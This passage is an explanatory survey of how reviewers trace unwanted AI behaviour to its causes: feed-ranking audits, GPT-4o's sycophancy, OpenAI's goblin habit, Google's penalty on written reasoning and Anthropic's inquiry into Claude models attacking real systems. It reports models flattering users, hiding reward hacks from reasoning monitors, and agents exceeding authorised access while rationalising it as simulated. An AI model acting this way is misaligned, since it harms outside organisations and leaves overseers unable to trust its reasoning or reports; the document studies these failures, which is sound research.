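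A change of software allows an easier comparison. Jabri's method works if the old version keeps running unseen and the company changed it for reasons unrelated to the outcome. The official in charge told Jabri that the change was random. If the police had added burglary because burglaries were rising, Jabri could have mistaken that rise for an effect of patrols. Most of the extra work is in keeping the old model, its inputs and its unused decisions. The test adds few ethical concerns because nobody loses a service for the research, but privacy law may require an agency to delete personal data that the old version needs.

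Reviewers can also trace a feedback loop by running two copies of the model from the same records and letting only one copy's decisions affect the data it receives later. Chapman, Grylls and colleagues ran a policing algorithm on invented crimes scattered at random, and hot spots still formed. They concluded that the choice of model can create a biased loop without biased data. But when they removed the feedback, no hot spots appeared. Semsar and colleagues argue that this counts against blaming the model alone, because removing the feedback changed the model's data but not the model. Limited police numbers may also have contributed to the hot spots, since only the ten top-ranked areas received patrols even when the areas hardly differed.

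A replay is quick and affects nobody, so ethics and law restrict little beyond access to personal records. But the logs contain only what happened after the decisions people made, so the reviewer has to assume what would have happened after different ones. Measured effects can replace some of these assumptions. For example, in a replay of the jurisdiction Jabri studied, a reviewer could lower serious crime and raise gunshot calls in patrolled boxes by the amounts Jabri estimated, instead of adding 20 percent to everything.

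## How are unwanted habits traced to engagement and reward signals?

Social media feeds and chatbots learn from people's reactions to what the software has already shown them, so they can distort their own data, much as police patrols can. Reactions such as clicks and thumbs-ups are easy to count but may have little to do with whether the person benefited. When a system develops an unwanted habit, reviewers try to find the signal that rewarded it, though a large model may have learned from many signals at once.

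### Why clicks and approval are weak evidence of benefit

Social media companies earn money from advertising, so they want to keep people entertained and on the site. *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good* points out that this goal is too general to determine which post a user should see next. Companies therefore predict how each user will react to each post. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) reports that in April 2023, Twitter (now X) ranked posts by predicting ten kinds of engagement, including replying, reposting and spending at least two minutes on a post.

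Economists call what people's behaviour shows they want revealed preferences, and what people say they want stated preferences. They often trust behaviour more, because people's answers may not predict what they do. But people also react on impulse. Suppose 100 people see two posts. An insult aimed at a rival party gets 12 replies, and 30 people say they want more posts like it. A gardening tip gets 4 replies, and 70 say they want more like it. A feed that ranks by replies will put the insult first.

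A thumbs-up is closer to a stated preference, but users usually give it before acting on the answer, when they may not know whether it is right. Someone told that their bad business plan is brilliant may be pleased with the reply until they run out of money. The company also learns nothing from users who never rate anything.

Researchers can also misread engagement data. *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media* links engagement on Facebook and Twitter to posts about political opponents, but describes its results as correlational, despite the word "drives" in its title. The ranking software may have promoted those posts, or users may have chosen to follow people who write them. Studies of YouTube found that viewers often reached extreme channels through their own subscriptions or links on other sites, although many people had earlier suspected YouTube's recommendations of leading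 them there.

### The Twitter audit

Milli and colleagues designed their study to separate the effect of Twitter's ranking from users' own choices. In February 2023, they recruited 806 American users, who installed a browser extension. The extension saved the first ten posts in each person's ranked feed, covering the page as it worked so that nobody could read the posts in advance. At the same time, the researchers collected the ten most recent posts from the accounts that person followed.

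Participants then read both sets of posts in random order. They answered questions about each post, including what emotions it expressed, how it made them feel, and whether they wanted Twitter to show them posts like it. The researchers had published their hypotheses and analysis plan beforehand, which kept them from choosing the most striking outcomes afterwards.

The chronological list controls for whom a person follows. The last survey question addresses a different objection, that users may like angry posts but have no way to ask for them. If that were true, they would say they wanted more of what the ranked feed contained.

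The table gives the main differences between the feeds in standard deviations, which measure how widely scores varied among the chronological posts. A plus sign means the figure was higher for the ranked feed.

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all posts | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political posts | +0.75 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards the other political side | +0.24 |
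| Readers' feelings about their political opponents | −0.17 |
| Readers' wish to see such posts, all posts | +0.06 |
| Readers' wish to see such posts, political posts | −0.18 |

Users liked the ranked posts very slightly better overall, but they liked the ranked political posts less. Twitter's own randomised experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the ranked feed. For political posts, then, the feed did well on engagement but poorly on users' stated preferences. The ranked posts left readers angrier, sadder and more anxious, but also a little happier.

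Because the researchers compared two lists for the same person at the same time, their result is good evidence that the ranking selected angrier posts than users' choice of accounts would explain. It does not show which of the ten predictions was responsible, because outsiders could not switch off individual predictions. The posts in the two lists also differed in age, since the chronological list held only the newest ones.

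The researchers then built a third feed. They scored each of a participant's roughly twenty posts 1 if the participant wanted more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they did not, and kept the ten with the highest scores. This feed was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, but almost entirely because it dropped posts from the reader's political opponents and posts that attacked the reader's own side. The share of posts attacking the other side stayed about the same. When they broke ties by ranking hostile posts lower, hostility fell sharply without pushing readers further towards their own side.

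Stated preferences are therefore a better proxy than engagement for some purposes, but they aren't ideal either. A company that wanted its users to understand their opponents would have to aim for that separately. It might not lose much engagement by doing so. Milli and colleagues cite an experiment by Piccardi and colleagues in which moving hostile posts down Twitter feeds did not reduce how much people liked and shared posts.

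The audit has several limits. Its participants were younger than Twitter users in a national election survey (53 percent were under 35, compared with 33 percent) and more often Democrats. They rated every post, while people normally scroll past many. The study also captured a single moment. Over the years, ranking influences whom people follow and what authors write, so the chronological feed may already contain some of its effects, and the measured differences would then understate them. But the changes in readers' feelings may fade. Experiments lasting up to three months on Facebook and Instagram found no significant effect of ranking on political hostility.

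In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) start from a similar view of engagement, which they call at best an indirect proxy for the values people say they hold. They studied the values expressed in the X feeds of 715 American users.

### The GPT-4o update

In *Narrow Metrics Teach AI Agents to Cheat, Hack, and Flatter*, the economist Acemoglu (2026) argues that AI companies are repeating social media's mistake by training models on narrow measures such as approval and engagement. This is an opinion article, and Acemoglu concedes that the models are too opaque for anyone to be sure. The companies' own post-mortems provide more direct evidence, although outsiders can't check most of it.

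In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, made it noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25. By Sunday it saw that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

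OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A simplified calculation shows how a useful signal could do this. Say that a user asks about a bad business plan, and that training combines two scores:

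R = (1 − w) × primary score + w × user-rating score

| | Primary score | User-rating score | R when w = 0.2 | R when w = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank answer | 8 | 5 | 7.4 | 6.8 |
| Flattering answer | 6 | 9 | 6.6 | 7.2 |

Training makes the frank answer more likely when w is below one third and the flattering answer more likely when w is above it. The frank answer gets the higher primary score in both cases, so a reviewer who examined only that score would find nothing wrong. These numbers are invented, and OpenAI did not publish its weights.

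Before release, the model did well on the company's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, though several were more concerned about tone and style than about sycophancy. The company had no release test for sycophancy, even though its published guidelines discourage it and staff had discussed the risk. Managers chose to go with the users' reactions over the testers' impressions.

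The user trial was a weaker check than it looked because it measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other things, and the new reward came from the same kind of rating. A model that had learned to earn approval by flattery would therefore do well in the trial by flattering users. The health-cost model passed its tests for much the same reason, since developers judged it by how well it predicted costs.

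In a post published a week after the release, OpenAI called its explanation for the sycophancy an "early assessment" and said that each of the changes "may have played a part". The update also altered how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly.

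The rollback is good evidence that something in the update caused the problem, because the earlier version gave more balanced answers. But the rollback removed all the changes together, so it can't show whether the ratings were responsible. The emergency change to the instructions can't show this either, because it reduced the problem without changing the training. With three suspected changes, a full test would require training eight versions of the model, one for each combination. It would also show whether the ratings did harm only when combined with another change.

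The company promised to test for sycophancy and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release. These fixes apply to testing and approval, and the company's list did not include removing user ratings from the reward.

### How OpenAI traced the goblins

A year later, OpenAI published *Where the goblins came from* (2026), a more detailed investigation of a much less harmful habit. Starting with GPT-5.1, the company's models increasingly used goblins, gremlins and other creatures as metaphors. Staff traced this to a reward signal.

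The first clue came in November 2025, when users complained that the model was too familiar and staff began to look for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few goblins in the model's responses asked staff to include the word in their search. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 percent after GPT-5.1 launched, and "gremlin" by 52 percent. The figures linked the habit to the launch date but did not explain it, and nobody found it alarming then.

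Mentions of creatures became even more common with GPT-5.4, and this time staff looked at where they appeared. ChatGPT offered a "Nerdy" personality, whose instructions asked for a playful and enthusiastic mentor. The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5 percent of all responses but 66.7 percent of all mentions of "goblin", about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

OpenAI reasoned that a trend picked up from the internet would have been spread more evenly across personalities. That is fair, but the concentration of these metaphors in the nerdy personality still has at least three possible explanations. The personality's instructions could have prompted the metaphors directly, people who choose a nerdy assistant might talk more about fantasy games, or training for this personality might have rewarded the words.

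To test the last explanation, staff used Codex, the company's coding agent, to compare outputs that the model had written during training. For each problem, they could set answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" beside answers without either word and look at the scores:

uplift = average reward with the words − average reward without them, on the same problem

Comparing answers to the same problem matters because some subjects make goblins more likely to come up and may also earn higher scores for other reasons. The reward signal that the company had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. In 76.2 percent of the datasets that staff checked, it tended to give higher scores to answers that mentioned creatures.

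The post omits the number of datasets, which partly determines how strong that evidence is. The smallest number that gives 76.2 percent is 21, with 16 of them positive. If the reward had no tendency either way and the datasets were independent, 16 or more would come out positive about one time in 75. With more datasets, chance would be an even less likely explanation. But staff picked the most suspicious of several reward signals, which makes a chance result easier to find. Knowing the size of the uplift would also help, because a small advantage matters less than a large one.

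Paired scoring also can't show whether the reward favoured the word "goblin" or other playful features that probably appear in the same answers. A reviewer could check by replacing "goblin" with "bug", leaving the rest of the answer unchanged and scoring it again. Training would have made goblins more common in either case, since it reinforces whole answers, but the repair would differ. If the reward favoured a general style, other tics could still appear after "goblin" was filtered out. Staff did find similar tics, including raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, although most uses of "frog" turned out to be legitimate.

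The reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy instructions, so it did not by itself explain why the model mentioned goblins without them. Staff therefore tracked both conditions during training. As mentions rose in answers with the instructions, they rose by nearly the same proportion in answers without them. OpenAI concluded that the habit had probably transferred from the first condition to the second. Another training change that affected all answers could produce the same pattern, but its timing would have to match that of the Nerdy training closely.

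The case therefore contains both kinds of failure that reviewers look for in reward-trained systems. The unwanted words scored well under the Nerdy instructions, which points to a misspecified reward. The model also used them where that reward did not apply, which is closer to misgeneralisation. A developer who corrected only the instructions would miss the second failure.

### Why the next model still had the habit

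OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and mentions by GPT-5.4 Thinking fell. The drop is limited evidence of what caused the mentions, because if two thirds of them came from that personality, removing it should cut the total by about two thirds whatever the cause.

GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned creatures more often than GPT-5.4 had. It had begun training before anyone found the cause. By then, the habit could also reach new models through supervised fine-tuning, a common step in which developers train a model on examples of good answers, some of them written by earlier models. After a reward made goblins more common in a model's answers, some of those answers became examples for further training. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many items containing "goblin" and "gremlin".

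The company removed the reward that favoured creatures and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had already learned the habit, so the company added an instruction in Codex to suppress mentions of goblins and published a command that let users turn it off. Like the emergency change to GPT-4o, the instruction addressed the behaviour but not its cause.

The GPT-5.5 case shows that the habit could survive in a finished product without the Nerdy personality. It can't show how much of the habit came from the reward and how much from recycled text, because the model may have been exposed to both. Training one model without the reward and another without the recycled text would separate the two effects. OpenAI's post does not report such a comparison, so its account of the cause rests on several consistent findings.

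### Google's penalty on written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read this chain of thought for signs of cheating. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking to this reasoning. The penalty was intended to make the model exploit fewer flaws in its reward, but a model can also avoid such a penalty by continuing to hack without mentioning it in its reasoning.

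Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives the results of a small training run that did not contribute to any released model. During training, the frequency of hacking-related terms in the model's reasoning fell by 61 percent, while features associated with hacking became 26 percent more common in its solutions. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

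The 61 percent fall is in the use of certain words, not in the number of hacks the model admitted to. If the number of hacks rose in line with the suspicious features, every 100 at the start became 126 by the end. Silent hacks would then have risen from about 11 to 46, while admitted ones fell only from 89 to 80. The model may have used fewer incriminating words in each admission, or words that the count did not include. A developer who relied on that count would have concluded that hacking had fallen by more than half when it was increasing.

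In a similar run, done after Google had stopped making the reasoning visible, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant throughout training. This comparison supports Google's conclusion that pressure on the reasoning caused the fall in the first run.

The comparison matters because a model's reasoning can become less informative for several reasons. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) identifies a badly specified reward as one and lists others, including accidental leakage of the reasoning into grading, which is what happened at Google. If an ordinary flaw in the reward had been enough to reduce mentions, they should have fallen in the second run too, provided that it had the same flaw.

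The evidence is weaker on why the hacking itself increased. Models can learn to exploit a flawed reward during training whether or not anyone penalises their reasoning, as Çağatan and Zhao's text games showed. The two runs were also only "comparable", and a single pair of small runs can differ by chance. Still, Dragan and Popa cite the episode as an example of why Google does not penalise its models' written reasoning. That is a sensible precaution even if the size of the effect would differ in a larger model.

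### Which evidence is strongest?

The cases differ in how many explanations they leave open:

| Evidence | Example | What could still explain the result |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | Posts about political opponents get more engagement | Users chose to follow people who write such posts |
| Comparison with a baseline | Twitter's ranked feed is angrier than the chronological one | Any other difference between the feeds, such as the age of the posts |
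| Concentration in one condition | The Nerdy personality accounts for most goblins | Its instructions, its users or its training |
| Paired scoring | One reward scored goblin answers higher | The answers were more playful in other ways |
| Removal of several suspects together | The old GPT-4o was less sycophantic | Any of the changes, or a combination |
| Removal of one suspect | Mentions of hacking held steady without pressure on the reasoning | Chance, or another difference between the runs |

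Removing one suspected cause is in principle the most convincing of these methods, because it is a counterfactual test of the training itself. It is also the most expensive, so a company may be able to afford it only on a small model and then have to assume that a large one would behave the same way. If the two small runs differ in unknown ways, they may be less informative than an audit of 806 people who each saw both feeds.

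Concentration is much easier to measure and helps reviewers decide where to look next. The goblin investigators would have had little reason to suspect the Nerdy reward if mentions had been evenly spread. Their case is stronger than the explanation for GPT-4o because they made several separate checks, any of which could have counted against it. For example, the Nerdy reward might have scored answers with and without the mentions equally, or the habit might have become more common only under the Nerdy instructions.

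Paired scoring could have tested part of the GPT-4o explanation too, without training another model. Reviewers would take prompts like the one about the business plan, collect frank and flattering answers to each, and compare the scores from the user-rating signal with those from the primary one. If the user-rating signal did not score the flattering answers higher, it would be an unlikely cause. If it did, reviewers would still have to check whether it had enough weight to change the model. The test requires the original reward models or stored scores, which outsiders do not have.

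## Can investigators tell what a language-model agent was pursuing?

When a language-model agent does harm over hundreds of actions, reviewers have to infer what it was pursuing, and more than one goal is usually consistent with those actions. They can't measure a goal directly, the way they can count how often a model mentions goblins.

Inverse reinforcement learning infers an agent's reward function from its behaviour. A reward function is a rule that gives each situation a number, and the method assumes that the agent does as well as it can by that rule. In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000), Ng and Russell explained that this inference is difficult because many reward functions fit any given behaviour. One that always fits gives every situation zero, because then no behaviour is better than any other.

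### Changing the situation to separate goals

Suppose a robot starts in the first of three rooms in a row. At each of ten steps it stays where it is or moves to a neighbouring room, then collects the reward for the room it is in. Here are three possible sets of rewards:

| Room 1 | Room 2 | Room 3 | Best behaviour | Best behaviour if room 3 is locked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | Go to room 3 and stay | Anything |
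| 0 | 1 | 2 | Go to room 3 and stay | Go to room 2 and stay |
| 2 | 0 | 3 | Go to room 3 and stay | Stay in room 1 |

Investigators could watch the robot walk to room 3 a thousand times without learning which rewards it was trained on. They would learn more by locking the room, much as Langosco and colleagues did by moving the coin in CoinRun. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) prove in *Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that watching an agent in sufficiently different environments can reveal its reward function, up to a constant, if investigators know how reliably it picks better actions over worse ones.

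Investigators seldom know that about real agents, and an agent can also be mistaken. A robot trained to reach room 1 would walk to room 3 if its map were backwards. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) prove in *Occam's Razor is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents* that behaviour alone isn't enough to distinguish an agent's goal from its errors in pursuing it, and that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem.

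Researchers can change what a language model has learned about its situation. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) did this to distinguish models that pursue their task from models that pursue whatever their grader rewards, since the two usually give the same answers. They trained models on invented documents in which the grader liked one thing and another authority, such as users or the law, liked something else. They used copies saved at different stages of reinforcement learning to see whether it shifted the models' choices. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) could not reproduce the effect on Olmo 3, an open model, so it may depend on the model or its training.

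### Why Anthropic withdrew its first account

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) is the most detailed attempt so far to work out what a company's own deployed agents were pursuing when they did harm. It covers four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during cybersecurity tests built by the same partner. In each test, the model had to find a piece of secret information on a fictional company's computers. The model was told that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open, and the models attacked real organisations.

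Anthropic first described three of the incidents on July 30, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*. It considered them closer to operational failures, because the models regularly described the internet as a simulation in their written reasoning. On that account, the models were factually mistaken about their surroundings, like the robot with the backwards map.

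By September, Anthropic had concluded instead that the models' reasoning was biased towards treating the internet as simulated, and that the models had been reckless in pursuing the task. It said it had been in a hurry to disclose the incidents and should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based only on what they wrote.

Both accounts fit a model that attacks a real system while writing that the system is fake. They differ in what should happen when the evidence changes. If the model was simply mistaken, clearer signs of the real internet should make it stop. The investigators used four methods:

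| Method | What investigators do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Reading written reasoning | Compare the model's explanations with its actions | The model doesn't write down everything that influences it |
| Asking follow-up questions | Pause a copy of the run and question the model | The wording of a question changes the answer |
| Probing internal activations | Translate the network's internal numbers into words | The translation may be wrong |
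| Rerunning edited transcripts | Change part of the record and let the model continue | The edit may be unrealistic, and earlier bad behaviour stays in the record |

Anthropic trusts the first two most because researchers have the most experience with them. But both depend on the model's account of itself, which was in doubt. The company also used language models to classify most of the results, so it is more confident in differences between conditions than in any single percentage.

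### The same evidence in and out of context

The most serious incident occurred during a run of almost 1,900 actions by Claude Mythos 5. The investigators showed each tool result from the run, on its own, to a separate copy of the model and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The copies classified 79 percent of the results as signs of a real system. During the run, the model's reasoning had clearly treated only three results, about 1 percent, that way. It treated 72 percent as part of a simulation and did not address the question for the other 27 percent.

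The two figures aren't quite comparable, because the copies had to answer a question the original could ignore. The original had also been told it had no internet access, which gave it good reason to doubt any single sign that it was dealing with a real system.

That reason should have weakened as the signs accumulated. Suppose a model starts 99 percent sure that it is in a simulation, and each new sign is twice as likely to appear on the real internet as in a simulation. After seven independent signs, the odds are 128 to 99 that the internet is real. The model could reasonably stay confident only if the signs were not independent, for example because one very thorough simulation would produce them all. Mythos 5 wrote that it was in "a very elaborate simulated-internet environment", but it never tested this idea systematically.

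A second model, which Anthropic used only for internal research, ran such tests but still reached the wrong conclusion. In its reasoning, it counted 31 percent of the evidence from this period as signs of a real system, while a separate copy counted 66 percent. In 75 percent of the investigators' replays of the period, the model concluded that it was in a simulation, so the original error was not rare.

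Giving a model a task may be enough to bias how it interprets evidence. *The Profit Alignment Problem* (2026) reports that language models identified the same risks with or without a business mandate, but when they had one, their judgments of the situation's severity shifted in the direction it favoured. The objective caused this shift, since nothing else differed.

Biased reasoning can also mislead whoever reads it. One of Anthropic's language-model monitors flagged about 1 percent of Mythos 5's actions when it could see the reasoning. When the investigators removed the reasoning and left only the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50 percent.

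### Asking the model

The investigators paused copies of the Mythos 5 run at many points and asked whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model settled on its harmful plan, about 88 percent of the answers acknowledged that they might. By action 250, about 15 percent did, although the model had seen more evidence by then that the internet was real. This decline is hard to explain as an honest mistake that better information would have corrected.

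The answers also changed when the evidence stayed the same. During long runs, software replaces the older part of the record with a summary. Almost no answers acknowledged possible harm after the first summary, but about 40 percent did after the second. Mythos 5 also acknowledged harm 27 percent of the time when the investigators described the question as a private note that the operators would not read, compared with 13 percent otherwise.

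Some of the model's answers contradicted each other. When it conceded a small chance of real harm, the investigators asked why it was continuing. In 56 percent of these cases it withdrew the concession and said the environment was certainly simulated. It stopped or limited its actions in only 7 percent. In one exchange it first put the chance that its target was real at 5 percent. When asked why it was going ahead anyway, it called that number a lazy hedge and lowered it to 2 percent or less.

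The wording of a question can also push a model towards admitting fault. In a third incident, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but treated the company as part of the exercise, partly because its name was almost the same as the fictional target's. The model said yes 75 percent of the time when asked whether it had authorisation, but when asked who had granted the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's system, the model always conceded that it did not. The internal research model also conceded at least some bias every time the investigators suggested that its reasoning was biased.

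A sycophantic model might make these concessions whether or not they were true. The investigators could check by making the same accusation about a transcript whose reasoning was sound. If the model conceded bias there too, its other concessions would be little evidence of bias.

Repeating a question also helps, because a model's answers can conflict. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) describes a model, trained on examples of reward hacking, that gave one answer stating that its ultimate goal was to assume control and another stating that it had no hidden goals. An investigator who collected only one of these answers would badly misjudge how stable the model's account was.

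Even a consistent answer may not show what an agent was pursuing. *Honesty and Its Limits* (2026) discusses an argument by Evans and colleagues that training a system to say only what it believes could reward it for holding convenient false beliefs, which they call "strategic delusion". Anthropic found no evidence that Mythos 5 was explicitly aware of misleading anyone. Its statements may have been sincere but still shaped by the task.

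### Looking inside the model

As a network processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. Anthropic interpreted them with two tools. A natural language autoencoder is a model that writes a short description of an activation. The template lens measures how closely an activation resembles those that usually come before a particular word.

In 234 of Mythos 5's actions, the reasoning included an explicit statement that the environment was simulated. In 44 of these (19 percent), the autoencoder's descriptions instead indicated that something was real. The template lens detected signs of words such as "probably" and "perhaps" at 11.6 percent of positions in sentences describing the environment as simulated, compared with 8.2 percent in similar text. Both results suggest unexpressed doubt, but the autoencoder's descriptions can contain fabricated details, and the difference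 found with the template lens is small.

The tools also found signs of rationalisation in 103 of 2,430 answers in which Mythos 5 said its actions were harmless. In one description, the model was "building a justification for continuing". Anthropic points out that this may describe only the text, since the model was writing an argument that it could continue.

For the internal research model, the investigators looked for the same signs in a comparison group of answers in which the model accepted that the target was real and stopped. The signs appeared in none of these answers, and in 10 of the 210 in which the model said it would not attack a real target but carried on with the task. The comparison group may have been too small to be a useful control. If it consisted of the 15 remaining answers to the same question, a sign that appears in 5 percent of answers would be absent from all 15 about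 half the time by chance.

A more basic limit of this method is that information can be present in an agent's activations without governing its behaviour. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) found this in agents in a simple grid world. Editing an agent's written reasoning had a large effect on which action it preferred, while editing an internal representation linked to its decisions had much less. So evidence that Mythos 5 represented the internet as real would not show that it acted on that information, or that it deliberately ignored it.

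### Rerunning edited transcripts

The investigators used a counterfactual test to find out what the model's actions depended on. They edited the transcript just before a decision and reran the model from there many times. Another model simulated the results of any further actions, so the reruns could not harm anyone.

When signs of a real system were added just as Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan, it wrote that the target might be real in about 88 percent of reruns, up from about 11 percent. But the share of reruns in which it acted outside the exercise stayed at about 45 percent. Adding signs of a simulation made no clear difference to its actions either. This is the strongest evidence against the July account, because the model's behaviour stayed the same even when its stated view of its surroundings changed.

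Mythos 5 seems to have had limits on what it would do to finish. When the investigators added a line explicitly stating that it had reached a live system on the public internet, it never continued with its original plan, although in 22 percent of reruns it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. It stopped in 90 percent of reruns when a reminder to stay within the exercise came immediately before its next action, but in 40 percent when three of its own turns came in between. It never stopped without a reminder. Anthropic suspects a "momentum effect", in which the model continues a course of action mainly because it has already been taking it.

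Opus 4.7's actions depended on something else. It already described its target as real, so the investigators varied the evidence about permission as well:

| Change to the transcript | Reruns in which Opus 4.7 acted against the real system |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| A record showing that the company was years old | 67% |
| A notice from the system that access was not permitted | 23% |
| An instruction from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |

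Most of the remaining 23 percent only read data. The table supports the explanation that Opus 4.7 assumed it had permission and acted without checking. Investigators could not have established this by reading its reasoning, which almost never addressed whether it had permission.

The internal research model had stopped by itself when it recognised a real company's name, but when the investigators reran that moment, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5 percent of the time. If each stretch of ten actions carried an independent 5.5 percent chance of stopping, the model would stop within 100 actions about 43 percent of the time. If whatever kept it going in one stretch also kept it going in the next, it might never stop. Anthropic does not know which is closer to the truth.

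The model had gone looking for other systems after its assigned target shut down. In another edit, the investigators told it that it could end a broken task without penalty, and it always did so within four turns of finding the target gone. This suggests that it had kept going at least partly because it had no way to quit. In the fourth incident, which Anthropic has studied less closely, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its task eight times, but a fault in the test software prevented it.

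The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, found a similar gap between what a model said and what it did in a separate incident. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took actions beyond the scope of AISI's tests in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) edited the summary of the most serious run to include up to 16 pieces of evidence that the target was a real person unconnected with the test. After about four pieces, the model usually said, when asked, that continuing would be harmful and out of scope, yet it continued in every rerun even after all 16. When they added a section that explicitly told it not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 reruns.

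Six of the seven models the researchers tested often attacked in situations where they also said that attacking would harm real people. When asked only whether the person was real, just three models showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions, so the size of the gap depends partly on the question. The researchers also listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument that the models gave. For example, Mythos 5 inferred that the person was an AI because their project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, which many human programmers also use. All of the invalid arguments favoured the conclusion that the person was simulated, whereas random mistakes should sometimes have favoured the opposite conclusion.

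AISI and Anthropic shared findings while they worked, so their results are not fully independent. But they studied different runs and edited them in different ways.

Rerunning a transcript works less well for testing whether a model mistook reality for a simulation, because every rerun is a simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues left one model, GPT-6 Astra, out of this analysis because it too often recognised that the reruns were simulations. The original transcript may also be unreliable. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 7 percent of the agent transcripts they evaluated from another incident were falsified in places.

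### The search for a cause in training

Knowing what Mythos 5's actions depended on does not explain how it came to behave that way. Anthropic looked for the origin of the biased reasoning in its earlier models, the training records, and an alternative version of Mythos 5.

The comparison with other models used 12 scenarios designed to provoke biased reasoning. Each was run five times per model, and another model scored the severity from 1 (best) to 10. Mythos 5 averaged about 4, which was worse than the older Mythos Preview (about 2.4) but slightly better than the other older models (4.5 to 5.9). The newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 averaged less than 2. Yet in a simulated version of the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82 percent of runs, while none of the other seven models tested, including three of those older models, exceeded 39 percent. Biased reasoning alone does not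 seem to account for that difference.

The company then scanned training episodes for cases in which a model recognised a constraint and argued its way around it. It found such cases in 3.4 percent of Mythos 5's episodes early in reinforcement learning and 2.0 percent late. Most commonly, the model argued that a violation did not matter because the tests would not check for it. All of these cases were milder than the incident.

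Since the rate did not rise, Anthropic concludes that its training did not directly encourage the behaviour. This evidence is reasonable but indirect. Other parts of training could have lowered the rate while some tasks rewarded the behaviour, and the scan counted only the cases its classifier recognised. A better test would compare the rewards of episodes with and without biased reasoning on the same task, as OpenAI did with the goblins.

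One group of episodes resembled the incident more closely. In about 0.025 percent of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model justified reckless or dishonest actions by saying that its surroundings were simulated. Most involved mock websites where a flaw in the task made the intended solution unavailable. In one, the model paid for a ticket with a colleague's card, saying it was in a "sandbox anyway".

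During training, the model was right that it was in a simulation. Anthropic suggests that, because so many training tasks are simulated, its models may tend to assume they are in a simulation whenever they are uncertain. If so, the failure would be a misgeneralisation like CoinRun's. But the evidence only partly supports this explanation. In the tasks where the excuse was most common, its rate in Mythos 5 fell from 0.65 to 0.14 percent during training. Opus 5 finished training with a higher rate, 0.21 percent, yet did much better than Mythos 5 in the 12 scenarios.

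The strongest evidence comes from an alternative version of Mythos 5, known as a training fork. Anthropic copied the model midway through reinforcement learning and continued training the copy with a broader set of alignment tasks, such as impossible assignments in which it earned reward only for accepting failure.

| Version | Mean severity of biased reasoning | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Shared starting point | 5.2 | 6 |
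| Fork with more alignment tasks | 2.8 | 2 |
| Mythos 5 as released | 4.1 | 4 |

The fork shows that more alignment training can reduce biased reasoning, but not where that reasoning came from. The shared starting point already scored worse than either finished model, so the behaviour must have arisen earlier. Anthropic had left an early set of these alignment tasks out of the released model's training, partly because it suspected they made the model lazy. It now calls that a mistake and says the omission probably contributed to Mythos 5's unusual misalignment. The version without them also had a new penalty for unnecessary clarifying questions, which might have made the model less inclined to check what it was allowed to do. Testing the tasks and the penalty separately would show whether the penalty mattered.

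Anthropic says plainly that it found no definitive root cause and does not fully understand why the problem was so severe in Mythos 5.

### Could the reward itself favour such reasoning?

Baum (2026) argues in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* that ordinary training incentives are enough to explain this kind of behaviour. Baum considers agents that earn reward for completing a task and lose some when an imperfect monitor catches them breaking a safety rule.

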